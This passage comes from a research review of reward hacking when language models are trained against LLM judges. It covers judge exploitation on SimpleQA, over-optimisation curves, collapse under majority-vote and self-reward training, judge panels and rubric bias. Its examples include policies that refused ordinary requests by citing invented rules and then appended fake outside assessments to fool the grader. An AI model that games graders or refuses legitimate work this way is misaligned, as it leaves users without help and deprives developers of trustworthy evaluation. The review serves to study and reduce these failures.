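Su examined a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training. GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the answers correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer or its main words. Before training, the figures were 5.3% and 8.0%. Text matching is a rough test, but it gives no sign that the model had learned new facts. The size of the effect is less certain than its existence, because the post does not explain why the judge accepted 31.3% of this sample when the training curve had reached 95%.

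GPT-4o judged the same answers five more times and accepted between 32% and 34% each time, so chance variation in the judge was not the cause. The model had changed how it presented its answers, which were now long and had headings, lists and sections of invented background.

To test whether layout alone could sway the judge, Su asked GPT-4o to restructure answers from the unaffected models without changing their content. Their pass rates rose by 7 to 13 points. When a newer OpenAI model did the rewriting, their pass rates rose by 12 to 17 points, while the hacked model's fell slightly. This supports the idea that the hacked model had already found a layout the judge favoured. However, a strong model asked to restructure an answer may also correct it, and Su does not report how many rewritten answers contained the reference. The hacked model's answers gained 10 points on SimpleQA when GPT-4o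 rewrote them, which does not fit the claim that its layout was already close to the best possible.

Su then replaced the judge's long prompt, full of worked examples and special cases, with five lines asking whether the two answers meant the same thing. The problem did not return in many later runs. That doesn't make short prompts safer in general, since the most explicit prompt did best in the Countdown experiment. Su's case shows that a policy can learn to get wrong answers past a judge that has the answer key, and that this may happen only after hundreds of training steps with no sign of trouble.

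### The over-optimisation curve

In the 2022 experiments described earlier, where small reward models imitated a larger one, Gao and colleagues also fitted formulas to the rise and fall of the true reward. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from where it began. The true reward gained is then roughly

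best-of-N: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Here α reflects the early gains and β reflects how quickly the imitation's errors reduce them. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and answers get worse beyond that. Larger reward models and more data to train them generally gave better results. Larger policies started from a higher score and gained less, but peaked at almost the same distance.

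Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how that safe distance depends on data. They used a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward and trained models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Moving the policy further helps only until K reaches about log M. After that the developer risks over-optimising, and extra data pushes the limit back very slowly. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the achievable gain by only about 25% if the formula held exactly.

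A prompted judge has no comparable M, because nobody trained it on comparisons for the task, so a developer can't use the formula to decide when to stop training against it. Aouad and colleagues also derive the formula from a simplified model in which the rewards of different answers are independent and follow a bell curve. A judge's errors are not independent if many wrong answers share a feature that raises the judge's scores.

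### Weights, selection and prompts

A developer can optimise against a judge by training the policy, by selecting the answer with the highest score, or by repeatedly rewriting the policy's prompt until its scores improve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares these three methods. The paper contains no new experiments with language models, but it works through a numerical example with five possible answers, each with a true value and a score from a flawed judge.

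The average true value is 0.31 before optimisation. In one version of the example, the judge gives its highest score to a poor answer that the policy writes only 0.5% of the time. In the other, the top-scoring answer is worthless, and the policy writes it half the time. The table shows the average true value at the strongest setting for each method. The training and selection figures in the last column follow from the paper's formulas.

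| Method | Judge overrates rare answers | Judge overrates a common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training, modelled as free movement of probability | 0.40, after a peak of 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Selecting the best of up to 4,096 answers | 0.10, after a peak of 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Rewriting the prompt, modelled as a limited shift | 0.60 | 0.04 |

When the overrated answer is rare, selection works best with eight samples, then gets worse with more because the overrated answer turns up more often. The limited prompt change does well because it cannot concentrate entirely on that answer. But when the overrated answer is common, the same small change does serious harm. Wahi concludes that no method is always the safest, and that the distance a policy has moved is a poor guide unless a developer knows where the judge's errors lie. Real training and prompting are far more complicated than the example, so its figures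 don't show how often each method goes wrong in practice.

A reviewer can read and undo a rewritten prompt, while a change in the weights is very hard to interpret. Wahi gives a real example of hacking through a prompt, from earlier work on a system that looks for defects. A revised prompt raised the share of explanations that the judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in finding defects did not change.

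Developers often combine the methods, which lets an exploit pass from one to the next. A prompt may make a certain kind of wrong answer more common, and selection may make it more common still. If the selected answers later become training data, the model will keep producing it even after someone corrects the prompt.

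## When the judge shares the model's mistakes

A judge that shares the policy's mistakes can entrench them even when the policy has no loophole in the judge to exploit. This can happen in less extreme cases than the earlier example, where the policy was wrong in 90 of 100 samples. A wrong answer can take over even if it starts only slightly more common than the right one.

### One question, round by round

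Suppose a model gives one wrong answer to a question with probability 0.45, the correct answer with probability 0.35, and four other wrong answers with probability 0.05 each. The reward is agreement with itself. In each round, training multiplies every answer's probability by that same probability and rescales the results to add up to 1:

new probability = p² / (sum of p² over all answers)

In the first round the sum is 0.335, so the popular wrong answer moves to 0.2025/0.335, or about 0.60, and the correct answer to 0.1225/0.335, or about 0.37.

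| Round | Popular wrong answer | Correct answer | Four other answers together | Chance that two samples agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 | under 0.001 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.97 |

Accuracy rises slightly in the first round because the correct answer gains some of the probability that the rare answers lose. It then falls because the odds in favour of the popular wrong answer, which start at 9 to 7, are squared in every round, so its lead grows quickly.

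If the correct answer starts at 0.45 and the wrong one at 0.35, the same loop raises accuracy to 0.98. The last column of the table stays the same, so a developer who tracks only the model's agreement with itself can't tell the two cases apart.

Average accuracy can also hide the damage. With one question of each kind, the average rises from 0.40 to 0.50 over four rounds, even though the model has almost lost the ability to solve one of the two questions.

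### What the theory of self-rewarding guarantees

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove guarantees for a loop very close to this one. Their self-reward is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives to an answer, so no prompt asks the model to judge anything. In each round, the model writes n pairs of answers, and a variant of DPO fits a new model that should earn a high reward while staying close to the current one. If λ is the weight on staying close, the ideal new model gives each answer a probability proportional to

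p^(1 + 1/λ)

Setting λ = 1 gives the squaring in the example. The main theorem requires a smaller λ, which speeds up the process. At λ = 0.1, the probability of the popular wrong answer would rise from 0.45 to 0.94 in one round.

The theory measures a model's starting point by κ, the average over questions of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely answer. In the example κ is 1/0.45, or about 2.2. A model that spreads its probability over many answers has a large κ. Fu and colleagues first show that one round may not be enough for such a model. In the worst case, the share of questions on which its top answer still has a probability of 0.5 or less is at least roughly

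√(κ × log(number of candidate models) / n)

They then bound the share of questions on which the top answer has a probability of at most 1 − δ after T rounds. Leaving out logarithmic factors, it is no more than about

1 / (γ × δ × √n) × [1/√c + √κ / (1 + √(n × c))^((T − 1)/2)]

Here c is the top answer's lowest probability on any question in any round, and γ is the smallest gap between the log probabilities of the top answer and the runner-up. The theorem assumes that both are above zero and that the training can produce the ideal new model. More samples shrink the whole bound, while more rounds shrink the part that contains κ.

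The guarantee covers the model's confidence in its answers, not whether they are correct. The theorem defines the "optimal" answer as the one the model gives the highest probability, and the reward, assumptions and result contain no ground truth. Both versions of the worked example therefore satisfy the guarantee equally well. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference". The paper also claims that the loop overcomes poor initialisation, but this refers to a model that starts with low confidence in its answers, not one that starts with wrong answers.

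Even for confidence, extra rounds add less than the formula suggests. Because c covers the starting model too, κ can't be larger than 1/c. The part of the bracket that shrinks with more rounds is therefore never larger than the part that remains, so repeating the loop can at most halve the bound.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) shows theoretically that a reward for matching the model's most common answer drives that answer's probability to 1, whether or not it is right. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) extend the point to a range of rewards based on a model's confidence or self-agreement. All of these rewards sharpen the model's initial distribution, which helps if its confident answers tend to be right and fails badly otherwise.

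How often the majority answer is right depends on the difficulty of the task. Gupta and Joshi cite *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which reports that the majority answer was wrong on about 26% of MATH-500 questions and 73% of questions in the much harder AIME 2024 competition.

### Early gains from majority votes

Training on majority votes often works well at first. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025) trained models on a test's questions without the answer key. The model wrote 64 answers to each question, and the most common final answer became the label. GRPO then trained the model with a reward of 1 for answers that matched the label and 0 for the rest.

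Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Llama-3.1-8B also rose from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500, so the gains extended beyond Qwen models. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the Qwen model fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%. Single answers from the trained Qwen models were also correct more often than the original model's majority vote. Simply making the original model's most common answer to each question more likely would not explain this.

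Some of the improvement probably had little to do with mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of those of medium difficulty. On the easiest problems, training cut its average answer from 2,339 tokens, against a limit of 3,072, to 624, and raised its accuracy to 71.2%. It had probably failed many of them because its answers rambled or did not finish properly, and training on a vote can correct that without teaching the model any mathematics. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and the possible leak of MATH-500 mentioned earlier makes the Qwen scores less reliable.

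Zuo and colleagues attribute the success to what they call "lucky hits". At the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the majority labels were correct, yet 92% of the rewards were. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that the most common answer made up only 16.6% of the total. Even when the label was wrong, most wrong answers didn't match it and so correctly received a reward of 0.

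This explanation is incomplete, because rewards can be mostly correct and still reinforce a wrong answer. Suppose 5% of the answers to a question are correct, 16% give the same wrong answer, and the rest are scattered wrong answers. The vote assigns the correct reward to 79% of the answers. But it rejects every correct answer and accepts the popular wrong one, so its TPR is 0, its FPR is 0.17 and its J is −0.17. If nothing else affected the question, training would make the popular wrong answer more common. This happens whenever the most common answer is wrong, however many scattered answers the vote rejects.

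### Collapse in longer runs

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran a similar method for longer and tested it on competition problems outside the training set. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections of problems. On two, training on votes reached about the same peak accuracy as training on correct answers. On DAPO, a harder collection of about 17,000 problems, accuracy from training on votes peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell steeply, while training on correct answers continued to help.

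As accuracy fell, the model's agreement with itself rose sharply, because it was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. Giving one answer to everything earns the maximum reward, since all the samples then agree. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes two science questions on which Qwen2.5-3B still worked towards the correct answer, 68.4 grams for one and a formula for the other, but then gave 0 as its final answer to both. The model had not mistaken 0 for the correct answer, so this collapse is closer to ordinary reward hacking than to a shared mistake, even though the reward comes from the model's own answers.

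Later studies found the same rise and fall with other models and rewards. According to *Co-rewarding* (2025), majority-vote training led to a sharp decline in three Qwen models trained on MATH. He and colleagues conclude that the timing of the collapse depends more on the model's initial knowledge than on engineering choices. Gupta and Joshi report that in one run from He's group, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, while the model's reward kept rising. Even the most stable runs on a large training set collapsed by about step 1,000.

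Training is less likely to collapse on a small set of questions. When Shafayat et al. trained directly on the 30 AIME 2024 problems, the model settled on one answer to each problem, so every sample earned the same reward and training had nothing left to reinforce. He et al. also avoided collapse on small datasets, even when all of the model's initial majority answers were wrong. Larger datasets keep supplying new questions, so training rewards a shortcut that works on all of them.

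Shafayat's team delayed the collapse on DAPO by training only on the easiest third of the problems. They could pick these without an answer key by choosing the problems on which the model's answers agreed most. They also suggest using a small labelled sample to decide when to stop training. With a sample of 1% of DAPO, they located the peak closely enough to keep most of the gain on the other tests.

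Tracking only average accuracy on the sample would still miss losses on individual problems. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), cited by Gupta and Joshi, reports that models lost 21.6% of problems during majority-vote training and newly learned only 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed flat or rose. The same thing happens in the two-question example, where a reliable answer to one question makes up for the loss of the other.

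### Why a wrong majority doesn't always win

The worked example treats each question separately, but a language model uses the same weights for all of them. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that this is why majority-vote training can work when so many labels are wrong. Each training step combines the updates from a batch of questions. If the mistakes are unrelated, the updates they cause point in different directions and largely cancel, while the useful updates reinforce each other.

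To test this, Wilson and colleagues compared the update from majority votes with the update from correct answers, using the same samples. On each of five models, the two updates pointed in the same expected direction, within measurement error. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own reward accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. The first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base included 76 questions whose majority answer was wrong. They estimate that the combined update still favoured correct answers on 82% of these questions.

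Mistakes that follow a common rule don't cancel out across questions. When the team reversed 20% of the correct-answer rewards at random, the expected direction of the update did not change. When they reversed the same share by a rule based on response length, the cosine between the resulting update and the correct one fell to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. When the rule reversed 31%, the cosine was negative. A prompted judge that consistently favors some style is probably more like the length rule than like a vote, because its errors would recur across questions. The collapse to a single answer also fits this explanation, since giving that answer is the same change on every question.

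Training also corrected mistakes on questions the model had not practised. The model's majority answer was initially wrong on 66 hard MATH-500 problems. After 20 training steps it was correct on 13 of them, about three times as many as repeated sampling alone would be expected to change.

These results don't show that votes can replace correct answers over a full training run. After 20 steps, majority-vote accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes as the reward and to 84.5% with correct answers. In the run with votes, the gap between the vote's pass rate and true accuracy on the training questions grew from 0.09 to 0.15, but it hardly changed in the run with correct answers. Errors from successive steps also added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

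The comparison of updates also leaves out the model's most persistent mistakes. Wilson and colleagues exclude any question for which all 16 samples are wrong, because grading against the correct answer then provides no training signal. A majority vote can still provide a signal on these questions and reinforce the most common wrong answer. Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail on widely shared misconceptions, and when a model sees the same questions so often that errors accumulate.

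Zhu and Kang's experiment, described earlier, comes close to that situation, because every wrong label was an answer the model had produced. Gupta and Joshi report that training entirely on such labels lowered the model's MATH-500 score by 9.0 points. It also made the model less likely than before training to find a correct answer in several attempts. This fits entrenchment, in which the model's most common mistakes crowd out rarer correct answers. Still, the loss is small given that every label was wrong. If each question were independent, long enough training would eliminate correct answers. Shared weights may explain some of the difference, and so may improvements in formatting, which don't require correct labels.

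### Judges that favour familiar text

A judge may prefer text that resembles its own, even if it has no bias towards a particular answer. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could often distinguish their own summaries from those written by people and other models, and tended to rate their own more highly. When they fine-tuned models to recognise their own text better, this self-preference increased roughly in line with the improvement in recognition.

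Self-preference matters most when a judge compares different models. In a self-judging loop, all the answers come from the policy, and GRPO cancels out any bonus the judge adds equally to their scores. With accept-or-reject verdicts, the same bonus lets more wrong answers pass the threshold. Self-preference can also distort the ranking if the judge gives a larger bonus to the answers most typical of the model, which is close to rewarding answers for their probability under the model.

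Self-preference is not universal. In the GSM8K tests described earlier, Llama-3.1-8B was much stricter with its own wrong answers than with those by Qwen3-4B.

Using a judge other than the model being trained doesn't always avoid the problem. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied cases where one model wrote another's training data and a judge related to the writer scored the result. The judge and the writer were the same model, one was derived from the other, or both belonged to the same family. In each case, judges tended to favour the model trained on the related writer's data. If GPT-4 wrote a model's training examples, a good score from GPT-4 is weaker evidence of improvement than the same score from an unrelated judge.

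A judge's scores can also stop tracking quality without any training. In self-refinement, a model writes a draft, a judge comments on it and rates it, and the model revises it, often for several rounds. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested this on essays, using the same language model as writer and judge. The judge's ratings rose over the rounds, but human ratings did not. The severity of the problem depended on the size of the model and on how much of the conversation the writer and judge shared. The models tested were of an older generation.

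### When the judge changes too

Training a judge on its own preferences can reinforce the mistakes it shares with the model, so they may persist even as the model improves. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, described earlier, such training made the judge so generous that its average score came close to the maximum. Scores crowded near the maximum leave less room to separate a good answer from a mediocre one. An equal rise in both scores would do no harm, because a preference pair needs only a difference between them.

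Updating the judge may also make its verdicts inconsistent. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared two preferences in any model trained by DPO. One is the verdict the model gives when prompted to judge. The other is implicit in its weights and favours the answer whose probability has risen more relative to the reference model. They trained Mistral-7B with the Self-Rewarding method for three rounds and checked how often the two preferences disagreed.

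| Round | Disagreement on pairs from the previous round | Disagreement on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 49.5% |
| 2 | 48.6% | 50.3% |
| 3 | 48.3% | 52.5% |

Two coin tosses would disagree half the time. If the team counted tied scores as disagreements, the figures overstate how often the two preferences disagreed, but they show no sign that the preferences were converging on new answers.

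The disagreement on the older pairs is especially awkward because the previous version of the model had labelled them, and DPO had just trained the model to follow those labels. Zhou and colleagues therefore attribute most of this disagreement to a change in the judge, which would now reverse many of its earlier verdicts. The judge may have improved, in which case the previous round trained on poor labels, or it may be unreliable.

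One proposed remedy is to train the model's two preferences to agree and to use only pairs on which they do. The reported result is a 14% improvement in the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, along with better judging. But agreement between two preferences in the same model is limited evidence that either is right. If both reflect the same misconception, the filter keeps the faulty pair. Training them to agree also makes their later agreement less informative.

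Freezing the source of the reward can prevent some of this drift, depending on what the developer freezes. Shafayat and colleagues took majority votes from the original model once and used them as labels throughout training. This made training much more stable, with accuracy comparable to training on fresh votes. Labels fixed in advance differ from question to question, so the policy can't earn full rewards by giving one answer to everything. But a frozen scorer still evaluates new answers, so the policy can learn to exploit it. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a policy exploited a frozen measure of confidence after about 100 steps, while a measure that changed with the policy held up for the full 150. In other studies, longer runs collapsed with the changing measure too.

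Fixed labels also have drawbacks. Wilson and colleagues found that votes from the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh votes but gave far less of the update that correct answers would have given. Fixed labels also preserve every mistake the original model made, so a policy that later learns the right answer to one of those questions loses reward for giving it.

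## Stronger judges, panels of judges and rubrics

A developer whose judge accepts too many wrong answers can switch to a stronger model, let several models vote, or have the judge score separate criteria instead of the answer as a whole. In each case, the judge still reads a finished answer and decides whether it looks good. These changes can reduce mistakes on a fixed set of answers, but a policy in training can still learn to exploit the remaining mistakes.

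### More accurate judges

Replacing a weak judge with a stronger one can improve a policy considerably. Gupta and Joshi report that when Plesner and colleagues replaced Qwen3-4B with a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score rose from 70.4 to 87.1, close to its score with unit tests. In the experiments where judges with at most 81% accuracy made a policy worse, judges with at least 92% accuracy improved it.

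Once a grader is fairly accurate, raising its test score further may add little in training. xVerify, a language model built to check answers, is far more accurate than the rule-based checker Math-Verify. But using xVerify as the reward improved the policy by only 0.8 points more than using Math-Verify.

Some stronger judges are also less likely to accept empty answers, although size alone doesn't reliably predict this. In one set of tests, researchers replaced answers with a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted these 80.6% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 6.0%.

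A developer can also train a judge to reject the tricks that have already fooled it. Li, Wu and Liu did this after half of their training runs collapsed, and cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42. None of the eight collapses they had seen across two datasets happened again. But when they searched for new tricks, they found some that the retrained judges accepted between 9% and 31% of the time.

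### Judges that reason before scoring

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether a judge is harder to exploit if it writes out its reasoning before giving a score. Like Gao and colleagues, they treated one large model's scores as the true reward. This gold-standard judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers to general requests from 0 to 9.

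The team fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 of these scores. Some learned to give a score directly. Others, with up to 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning and were then trained with GRPO to match its scores. The team then trained three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) on the smaller judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps, and used gpt-oss-120b to grade their answers to 1,000 new requests.

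Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended in severe reward hacking. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then fell. A larger judge delayed the fall and raised their peak, but neither a larger judge nor a penalty for moving away from the starting policy prevented the fall.

With the reasoning judges, the policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000 and then much faster. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the policies had learned to deceive the gold-standard judge too. The policies refused ordinary requests by citing invented rules, then added text presented as an outside assessment that praised the refusal.

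The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. In the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers. On the creative-writing prompts, the Llama policy beat the baseline model about 90% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5. On the harder general prompts, it scored 39.1%. The other two policies did less well on the benchmark.

The results matched the judges' test scores poorly. The table shows each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on 738 ordinary answers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and is 100 for perfect agreement.

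| Training judge | Agreement | Policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with written criteria | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning, without imitating gpt-oss-120b | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning, after imitating gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning, after imitating gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | Kept rising |

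Training with the judge that had the highest agreement led to reward hacking, and two judges with almost identical agreement led to opposite results. This is probably because the test answers came from ordinary models that had not been trained to score well with these judges. A developer could therefore learn little from agreement on such a test about how a judge would behave as a reward.

It is hard to tell how much the reasoning judges improved the policies, because Liu and colleagues measured quality almost entirely with other language models, which the policies deceived. The successful judges had learned to reason like gpt-oss-120b and may have inherited its weaknesses, although the result with GPT-4.1 suggests that these weaknesses are more widespread. Reasoning seems to have made simpler exploits less rewarding, since policies trained with a judge that reasoned only briefly hacked it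 more severely. But running the reasoning judge took as many computers as training the policy.

### Why votes need independent errors

A panel helps when its members make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 80% of the time.

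Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far real judges fall short of independence. Nine models from seven families, among them GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of the 1,000 pairs, the correct label was the one most often chosen by 100 people. Kohli then converted the correlation between the judges' errors into a number of effective votes:

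effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err together. ρ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6 independent votes.

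The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for its best member, Qwen3-32B. A panel of independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the panel scored 2.5 and 6.5 points below its best member. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. People also disagreed about many of these sentences, so some of the judges' errors may be defensible readings. But Kohli also found about two effective votes on RewardBench, a test in which judges choose the better of two answers.

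Asking the same judge several times adds even less. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled repeated verdicts on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs designed to mislead judges. Errors across the repeated verdicts correlated at 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 judges and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax judges. By Kohli's formula, five votes from one judge are worth about 1.04 independent votes at a correlation of 0.95, and about 1.3 at 0.70.

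With Qwen3-1.7B as the judge, using five votes instead of one raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. This result is weak evidence about voting, because the judge was wrong more often than right, so a majority of independent votes would have been less accurate than a single vote. Across all the single-model panels, though, a formula that included the correlation between votes predicted accuracy to within two points, while one that assumed independence was typically off by eight or nine. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than independent voters would have done.

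A panel still protects a developer who doesn't know which judge is best. Kohli notes that earlier work favouring panels compared them with the average judge, which is easier to beat than the best one. With enough labelled answers, the developer can find the best judge and may not need the others.

Weighting judges' votes by accuracy or by estimated error rates closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap to independent voting, even with access to the correct labels. Gupta and Joshi cite a study with a more positive result, in which modeling the judges' shared errors beat majority voting on most benchmarks. Neither study used the combined verdicts to train a policy.

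### Giving a minority a veto

If most judges are too lenient, a developer can let a few dissenters overrule the rest. Jain and colleagues tried this with the 14 judges from their Python-feedback experiment. Under their minority-veto rule, the panel rejected any feedback that at least four judges called invalid. The panel rejected 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% under a majority vote, and accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

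The veto was also less affected by missing verdicts than majority voting was. About 9.7% of the judges' outputs had no usable label, which caused majority voting to misestimate one model's share of valid feedback by as much as 14.8 percentage points. After the team repaired most of the gaps, the largest error was 4.8 points with majority voting and 2.8 with the veto.

The veto's estimates were accurate partly because its mistakes nearly cancelled out. The panel wrongly accepted about 5.2% of all items and wrongly rejected about 4.2%, and each error would produce a wrong reward in training. The panel's J was 0.26, lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.37 on its own. The researchers also needed human labels to find the best threshold, and a threshold that suits one mix of answers may not suit another.

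### Training against a panel

The strictest veto lets any one judge reject an answer. Zhou applied this rule to a panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, which judged the GSM8K answers from the self-judging experiment. Before training, the panel accepted 44% of the wrong answers. After the policy trained on its own verdicts alone, the panel accepted 65% on average over three runs, and 55% in the run with the smallest change.

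In the 55% run, the panel was barely stricter than Llama alone, which accepted 57% of wrong answers. If the judges had the same false positive rates but made their errors independently, they would have unanimously accepted 47%. The panel also rejected more correct answers than its most lenient members did, so its J before training was 0.31, the same as Qwen3-4B's alone.

Using the panel's verdict as the training reward did not solve the problem either. The policy learned to satisfy all three judges at once, and the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. J fell from 0.36 to 0.06 and accuracy did not change. A fourth judge, Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, also accepted more of the wrong answers, 85% after training compared with 56% before.

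A panel can still avoid many of a single judge's mistakes when the policy has not been trained against judges. On the LiveCodeBench programs, the strictest of three judges accepted 26% of the wrong programs, while all three agreed to accept only 16%. The 16% rate was still 2.4 times what would be expected if the judges were independent.

### Why a different voting rule would not help

Zhou also offers a general argument about voting, which covers majority votes, minority vetoes and unanimous panels. It makes four assumptions:

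- Every wrong answer has some level of plausibility, s, to which all the judges respond.
- A higher s never makes any judge less likely to accept the answer.
- Once s is fixed, the judges' remaining errors are independent.
- The voting rule is monotone, meaning that an extra vote to accept can never turn an acceptance into a rejection, and it accepts any answer that all the judges accept.

Raising s can then turn votes to reject into votes to accept, but not the other way round. A monotone rule can respond only by accepting more often. The chance that it accepts a wrong answer is also at least the product of the judges' separate chances, so it approaches 1 wherever all of those do. For a panel of three judges, the arithmetic looks like this:

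| Chance that each judge accepts a wrong answer | Chance that a majority accepts it | Chance that all three accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 13% |
| 80% | 90% | 51% |
| 95% | 99% | 86% |

A stricter rule has a much lower false positive rate on answers produced before training. But if training makes wrong answers more plausible, the rate rises under every rule, and no monotone rule can reliably reject answers that convince every judge.

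Assuming that the judges' remaining errors are independent favours a unanimous panel, because any further agreement between the judges would make it accept more wrong answers. The assumption of a single shared signal is more doubtful. In the self-judging experiment, Llama's false positive rate rose much less than those of the larger Qwen judges, so the judges may have responded to partly different features. Adding a judge with different weaknesses can improve a panel more than adding another of the same kind. The argument doesn't prove that a policy can convince every judge of its wrong answers. The evidence for that comes from the training runs, which used three small judges and school maths.

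### Scoring by separate criteria

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, usually written for one particular question. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and each criterion has a weight. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the usual formula:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives five points for advising emergency care, three for listing warning signs and two for asking about medication. An answer that meets the first and third criteria gets 7 of 10 points, a reward of 0.7. Checking one criterion at a time is a narrower task for the judge than grading the whole answer, and a developer can see which criteria produced the reward.

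Individual verdicts can still be difficult. Gupta and Joshi cite a test of 18 judges on the harder half of a set of disputed criteria, in which balanced accuracy (the average of TPR and TNR) ranged from 55.7% to 84.8%, equivalent to a J of 0.11 to 0.70.

Rubrics can improve training even if they don't improve a judge's test score. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge with a checklist was less accurate on RewardBench than specialised reward models, but training with it produced better policies. Results also depend on how the rubrics are written. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, a policy scored 35.9 after training on rubrics based on reference answers and 32.0 after training on rubrics written without them.

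### Planting biases in a rubric judge

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied how a policy finds a rubric judge's biases. Qwen3.5-27B scored each answer against a rubric, and the reward was that score plus a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contained a chosen feature. The feature was a set of specific words, a blessing, praise of the answer itself or a particular layout. The researchers recorded the score and the bonus separately, so they could see when the policy began to earn the bonus at the expense of the task.

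They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions, with one feature at a time. Six of the eight combinations of task and feature led to reward hacking. The odds ratio in the table compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers.

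| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | None | – | – | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Specific words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Layout | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Health | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| Health | Blessing | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Health | Specific words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
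| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

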